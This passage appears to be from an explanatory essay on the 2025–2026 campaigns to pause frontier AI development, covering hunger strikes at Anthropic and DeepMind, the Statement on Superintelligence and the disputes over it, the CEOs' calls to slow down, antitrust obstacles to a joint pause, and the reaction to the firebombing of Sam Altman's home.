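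Samin was right that a promise alone would not halt anything. But his test was whether the target could grant the demand, and Trazzi's demand passes that test much more easily than Reichstadter's. Trazzi's harder problem was putting pressure on DeepMind. A participant who had talked to him beforehand argued that DeepMind had no reason to give in to strikers who did not mean to risk their lives, and that nobody should want strikers to take that risk. By this account, Trazzi's main hope was that others would follow his example. Sheremet did, which brought more publicity but gave DeepMind no stronger reason to answer.

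On a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, commenters debated whether evidence supported the hunger strikes. One argued that a hunger strike can either coerce its target or attract attention. This commenter ruled out coercion in this case, expected attention mainly from people who already agreed, and said the strike might encourage others to harm themselves. Another commenter had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that such protests work. This person doubted that the finding applied to hunger strikes, but thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss protest in general.

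That caution seems right, because a crowd of a hundred thousand shows politicians how many voters care about an issue, and three hunger strikers cannot. Research on mass protest is therefore little help in judging whether the strikes worked. They did get coverage beyond people who already agreed, in outlets including Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge. Trazzi later released a 22-minute documentary about the London strike and cited this coverage, along with support from DeepMind employees, as the strike's main results. He was judging his own project, and neither result is a change in what DeepMind did.

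### Silence, then marches

Morgan reported that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded. When Reichstadter ended his strike, he blamed governments as well as companies, writing of "the corrupt and inept governments of this world". He went back to direct action. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that police arrested him on 4 December 2025 outside OpenAI's offices, where a judge had barred him from going after an earlier arrest. He was already awaiting trial over protests there that predated the hunger strike.

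Trazzi's demand stayed in discussion longer. Stop The AI Race, the group with which he later organised marches, says Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. It also says Amodei suggested at the same meeting that they could "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved. This is a campaign's summary of two off-the-cuff answers, and being open to a pause is weaker than promising one. There is no evidence that the strike prompted either remark, and Trazzi had chosen his demand because it fitted what Hassabis was already saying.

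On 21 March 2026 the group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people, and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* reported nearly 200. Soares was part of the coalition. The marchers asked each chief executive to say whether the company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab "credibly" did the same, and the organisers wanted independent auditors to check. These additions fixed the weakest part of the 2025 wording. Trazzi noted that Anthropic had recently removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy.

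A second march followed on 11 July, with 13 groups and an expected 200 people, and this time the organisers named China in the condition. Sloan (2026), who marched, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general but admired the "elegance" of this specific request.

Between the two marches, Anthropic came closer to the demand than any company had before. The Anthropic Institute wrote that if there were systems to verify compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead treated this as a market leader declaring itself ready to halt its most lucrative work. The campaigners were less impressed because Anthropic had stated an expectation without committing to it.

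### The chief executives on slowing together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. He called for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he feared that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that hacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He did not mention protests and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

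The heads of the other big labs answered within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours for all four to endorse a slower pace. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, wrote that "the direction is correct". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join and said that each lab should make its own models safe. Under a conditional halt, his refusal alone is enough to release all the others from their promise if Meta counts as a major company.

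In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A joint slowdown in which every company keeps its place suits the leader. The protesters were also losing interest in promises. Trazzi announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall on 17 September to ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city, though this could at most push the work elsewhere. Samin had advised campaigners a year earlier to direct their demands at the federal government.

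### The antitrust obstacle

American law treats a company that pauses alone very differently from companies that agree to pause together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a company pausing alone runs little risk because it has made no agreement. A joint pause, however, looks like a deal to stop making products. Safety may not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

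A conditional promise is hard to classify as either a unilateral decision or an agreement. The first company to make one has no agreement with anyone, but once every rival has made the same promise, a plaintiff can argue that together they amount to an agreement. Four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company was by then called. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they said that the companies had coordinated largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement, because the executives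 had endorsed a direction without setting a common limit.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

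Felstead points out that a statute would remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with compulsory audits and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if he ever ceased to believe it could be built safely. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic Institute's statement in the spring that the world should have the option of one.

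Anthropic also chose to slow down slightly, regardless of what its rivals did. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

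## Where the demands differed and how commentators linked them

The three efforts produced four demands, because Reichstadter and Trazzi asked for different things. Only Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a means of enforcement.

| | The Statement | Yudkowsky and Soares | Reichstadter | Trazzi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Governments, by implication | Governments, by treaty | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
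| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs and the research behind them, everywhere | Anthropic's part in the race to AGI | Development of frontier models |
| Depends on others? | No condition given | Yes, above all on the United States and China | No | Yes, on all other major AI companies |
| What would end it | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in | In MIRI's draft, a long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work | No end given | No end given |
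| Enforcement | None | Inspections, chip tracking, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes | None | None |

### What would lift the ban

Signatories could add a comment of up to 600 characters, and some used it to disagree with the text. Soares wrote that scientific consensus "alone is not enough", because experts in such an immature field could all agree and still be wrong. He compared them to alchemists in 1100, whose consensus could not have guaranteed a potion of immortality. He also thought that the public should not have a veto over progress, so he had doubts about both conditions, but he signed anyway. Mowshowitz reported that Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel with allies over small differences.

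Another signatory, Tsvi, hesitated because the wording "sounds like it would be ok" to build superhuman AI given some consensus and public support. Tsvi thought it too dangerous even in many of those cases, but "technically" agreed with the text. Both positions are compatible because the Statement calls for a ban "not lifted before" the two conditions are met, so a government could keep the ban afterwards without contradicting it.

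Other signatories seemed to expect that someone would build superintelligence eventually. In Hardin's press release, Bengio wrote about what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and Russell denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense. But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, in the same release, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". A campaigner who gathered signatures encouraged this range of views by drafting sample comments for libertarians and for people who felt that never building superintelligence would be "an immense tragedy".

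At least one person who had signed the 2023 extinction statement declined to sign the new one because it required public buy-in. They wrote on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, that they would happily have signed with the scientific condition alone. Decades of living in California had made them sceptical of direct democracy. They argued that people instinctively dislike free speech, immigration and free markets, and have them only because elites took a stand. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever.

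### Whether a call needs a mechanism

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before joining a think tank, thought the Statement was counterproductive. He argued that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and preventing that would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

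The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a declaration can create common knowledge before anyone has a plan. He also asked why the organisation Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball conceded some of this and accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery. He said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply opposed superintelligence forever. He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under that rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed, because he had assumed that the drafters added the clause to win over people like Ball. Kokotajlo called the Statement "basically common sense" and agreed that it was not a detailed policy.

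Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict. The comparison shows that people can demand a ban before defining its terms. But a ban on superintelligence would be harder to draft, because those campaigners could point to children in factories, while nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

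The organisers deliberately kept the text short. According to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, they wanted the general public and policymakers to learn how many experts held this view, and they expected most people to be astonished. The Statement could inform them without specifying a mechanism. In a late 2025 podcast, Ball and Tegmark debated the separate question of whether anyone could turn it into law (transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*).

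Ball began with the problem of defining superintelligence in a statute. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and was speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers Tegmark feared, yet many definitions of superintelligence would forbid it. In practice, he said, a ban would mean allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 because GPT-7 seemed too frightening. Researchers would then have to build at least large parts of the forbidden system to find out whether it was safe. Only a specially approved group could do so, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel".

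Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Regulators could treat AI like medicines and require companies to show independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. A company with a very powerful system would have to show that it could control it, and the regulator would withhold approval until it did. Ball correctly observed that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban. The change matters because the experts would decide and the public would have no separate say, which would remove the Statement's second condition.

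Ball also had two objections to licensing. Aviation regulators check whether an aeroplane's parts and procedures meet detailed standards, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and no such standards exist for general-purpose AI. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to block useful products, for instance by demanding proof that a model would cause no job losses. He preferred to let courts deal with harms as they arose and to develop standards from experience over a decade or more. Tegmark thought this approach had worked for cars but could not work for a technology where one mistake is too many. Ball admitted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst disasters, since a company that caused $100 trillion of damage could never pay. But he thought extinction very unlikely, putting the chance at 0.01%, a figure he later said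 he had made up on the spot.

MIRI's model agreement meets some of Ball's objections. Because it caps computing, inspectors would not have to recognise a superintelligence, and no group would have the exclusive right to build one. But his worry about research still applies, since scientists could not build stronger models to study whether they were safe. His worry about power partly applies, because the American and Chinese vetoes would check each government but not the two acting together. If the halt ever ended, governments would still have to decide who could build the first superintelligence, and Ball's cartel might appear then.

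An OpenAI employee objected on LessWrong for a different reason, arguing that a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. A ban would therefore need inspections, which the Statement doesn't mention.

### Who should stop first

Within two days of the Statement's release, Tegmark divided people who work on AI safety into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A, as he described it, wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country got there first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. He wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards. Both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and he wanted the new Statement to separate them.

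Tegmark reported that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies to sign, and that none did. This is his own account, but none of their names appears among the signatures. Their refusal does not show what their employees think. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if not for the effect on his career. Tegmark therefore offered to let employees sign on the condition that five or ten colleagues did too. Trazzi had suggested the same solution for companies. The OpenAI employee who opposed the Statement encouraged colleagues to sign if they wished, and did not believe it would harm them professionally.

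Commenters on LessWrong disliked the division into camps. Raemon feared that asking people to pick a side would harden the division and discourage more nuanced views. Another commenter, whose name is missing from copies of the thread, was annoyed that Tegmark seemed to overlook a third position, which was to pursue global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination failed, and not have "a relatively responsible developer" stop by itself. That is a good objection to Reichstadter's demand but a weak one to the Statement, which would bind every developer, and to Trazzi's request, which would require nothing of DeepMind until its rivals agreed.

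*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by a self-described pessimist about alignment, argued that people do not have to choose between stopping the race by international agreement (Plan 1) and making superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues (Plan 2). Plan 2 seemed to receive far more money, so extra effort on Plan 1 might do more good, even in the view of someone who expects it to fail. The writer worried that Tegmark's question would push sincere supporters of Plan 2 closer to people who race for status and rationalise it afterwards. One commenter answered that the plans conflict in practice, because anyone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to run faster.

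Others defended the division. A supporter of the Statement argued that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it carefully had seemed to be allies, although their plans would have very different results. Camp B is itself divided between those who would never build superintelligence and those who would wait until it was safe. Several commenters saw no need to settle that yet, because both groups want the same moratorium first.

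A user who reposted Tegmark's essay on the effective altruists' forum concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A, and added that nobody had convincingly rebutted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter replied by citing a poll of 39 forum users, in which 13% wanted AGI never built, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if some event or threshold was reached, and 5% wanted to speed up in a safe American laboratory. The sample was small, and the reposter objected that it included no large donors or representatives of the main funders.

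In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gave further reasons why one company cannot end the race by stopping. He argued that if Hassabis tried to close DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere. Closing 5% of the industry, in his view, would only delay everyone's death a little, rather than save 5% of humanity. He similarly told people who proposed an American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. Those proposing the ban later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

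### Writers who joined the efforts

Mowshowitz opened his post on the Statement by writing that superintelligence poses large existential risks, "also known as: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". This reflects his own reasons for signing more than the Statement itself, which lists extinction last among several worries. Someone who fears only for jobs or civil liberties could sign it without accepting the book's argument.

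In September 2025, before the Statement appeared, an UnHerd article linked the hunger strikes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its writer mocked Trazzi for giving up, but argued that anyone who believes superintelligence will probably kill everyone is, if anything, "underreacting" by going on hunger strike. By the same reasoning, the treaty was not an overreaction either. The writer thought Yudkowsky and Soares were too confident of doom, but was uncomfortable with even the 1% risk of an AI takeover that two self-described optimists accepted. The writer most wanted to read a chapter-by-chapter rebuttal of the book by Amodei, Hassabis or Altman.

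The article makes a fair case that the strikers were sincere and consistent. It doesn't show that striking was sensible, since a drastic act can fit a belief and still achieve nothing. It also gives the strikers a single aim, stopping companies from building superintelligent AI, without distinguishing a unilateral halt from a conditional one.

*MIT Technology Review* grouped people more loosely in December 2025, when it published interviews drawn from conversations with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces the introduction, which calls them "doomers" but notes that many would reject the word. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Kokotajlo had all signed the Statement, but the introduction doesn't mention it, the book or the strikes. It is about whether the disappointing release of GPT-5 had discredited the doomers' outlook. Krishnan had said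 that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo called his remarks and similar ones by David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, "deranged and/or dishonest". Krishnan's claim looked weaker within a year, when the heads of most leading labs wanted a slower pace.

None of these writers offered evidence that the organisers had planned the three efforts together, though there were connections between them. Soares signed the Statement and later joined the coalition behind Trazzi's first march. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, FLI is the largest single funder of PauseAI, a protest group that took its name from FLI's 2023 letter. Reichstadter had once been involved in PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who leads its American sister organisation, said she expelled him and another activist because they wanted to break the law in their protests. The two then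 founded Stop AI. Such overlaps are ordinary in a small movement, and the expulsion points to conflict over tactics. No evidence has appeared of coordination, such as shared planning, joint timing or money from one effort to another.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break the glass doors with a chair. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that on 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

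Opponents of the campaigns quickly blamed the campaigns' language for the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the "doomers" had a dark view of humanity and that such ideas "do have consequences". Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book's title, which he misquoted. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports both remarks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She also pointed out that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Reichstadter's co-founder at Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices.

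Some evidence links the accused man to the book. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* found that a Substack account in his name had posted about it. But PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined the group's public chat server about two years before the attack, well over a year before the book came out. If that is right, his interest in the subject predates the book, though the book may have strengthened his fears. Nothing connects him to the hunger strikes or the Statement on Superintelligence.

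PauseAI said the accused had posted 34 messages, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack, as did Aguirre on the same day in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI added that peaceful movements give frightened people something constructive to do, and that without such movements isolated individuals would act with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, but the accused had found two such groups and neither had drawn him into its work.

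Wright took a middle position, holding nobody morally responsible for violence they had not encouraged but thinking it legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely. He then applied the question to the industry. OpenAI's president had given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation, and Wright saw no reason to treat the book as a bigger cause than the sense that rich people were blocking any political remedy. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted that the industry's leaders had used the same language for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

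Yudkowsky's essay answers the charge that his beliefs imply violence. He argues that, even setting morality aside, an attack on one executive or company could not prevent extinction because every other company would keep running. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often and that violence loses the sympathy of the public and politicians. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz defends the emphasis on whether violence works, arguing that almost everyone already agrees it is immoral, so its uselessness is what needs explaining.

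Yudkowsky argues that the force behind his treaty differs from street violence because states would announce the rules in advance and anyone could avoid the force by obeying them. With this argument, he answers people who treat the treaty as a disguised call for attacks by individuals.
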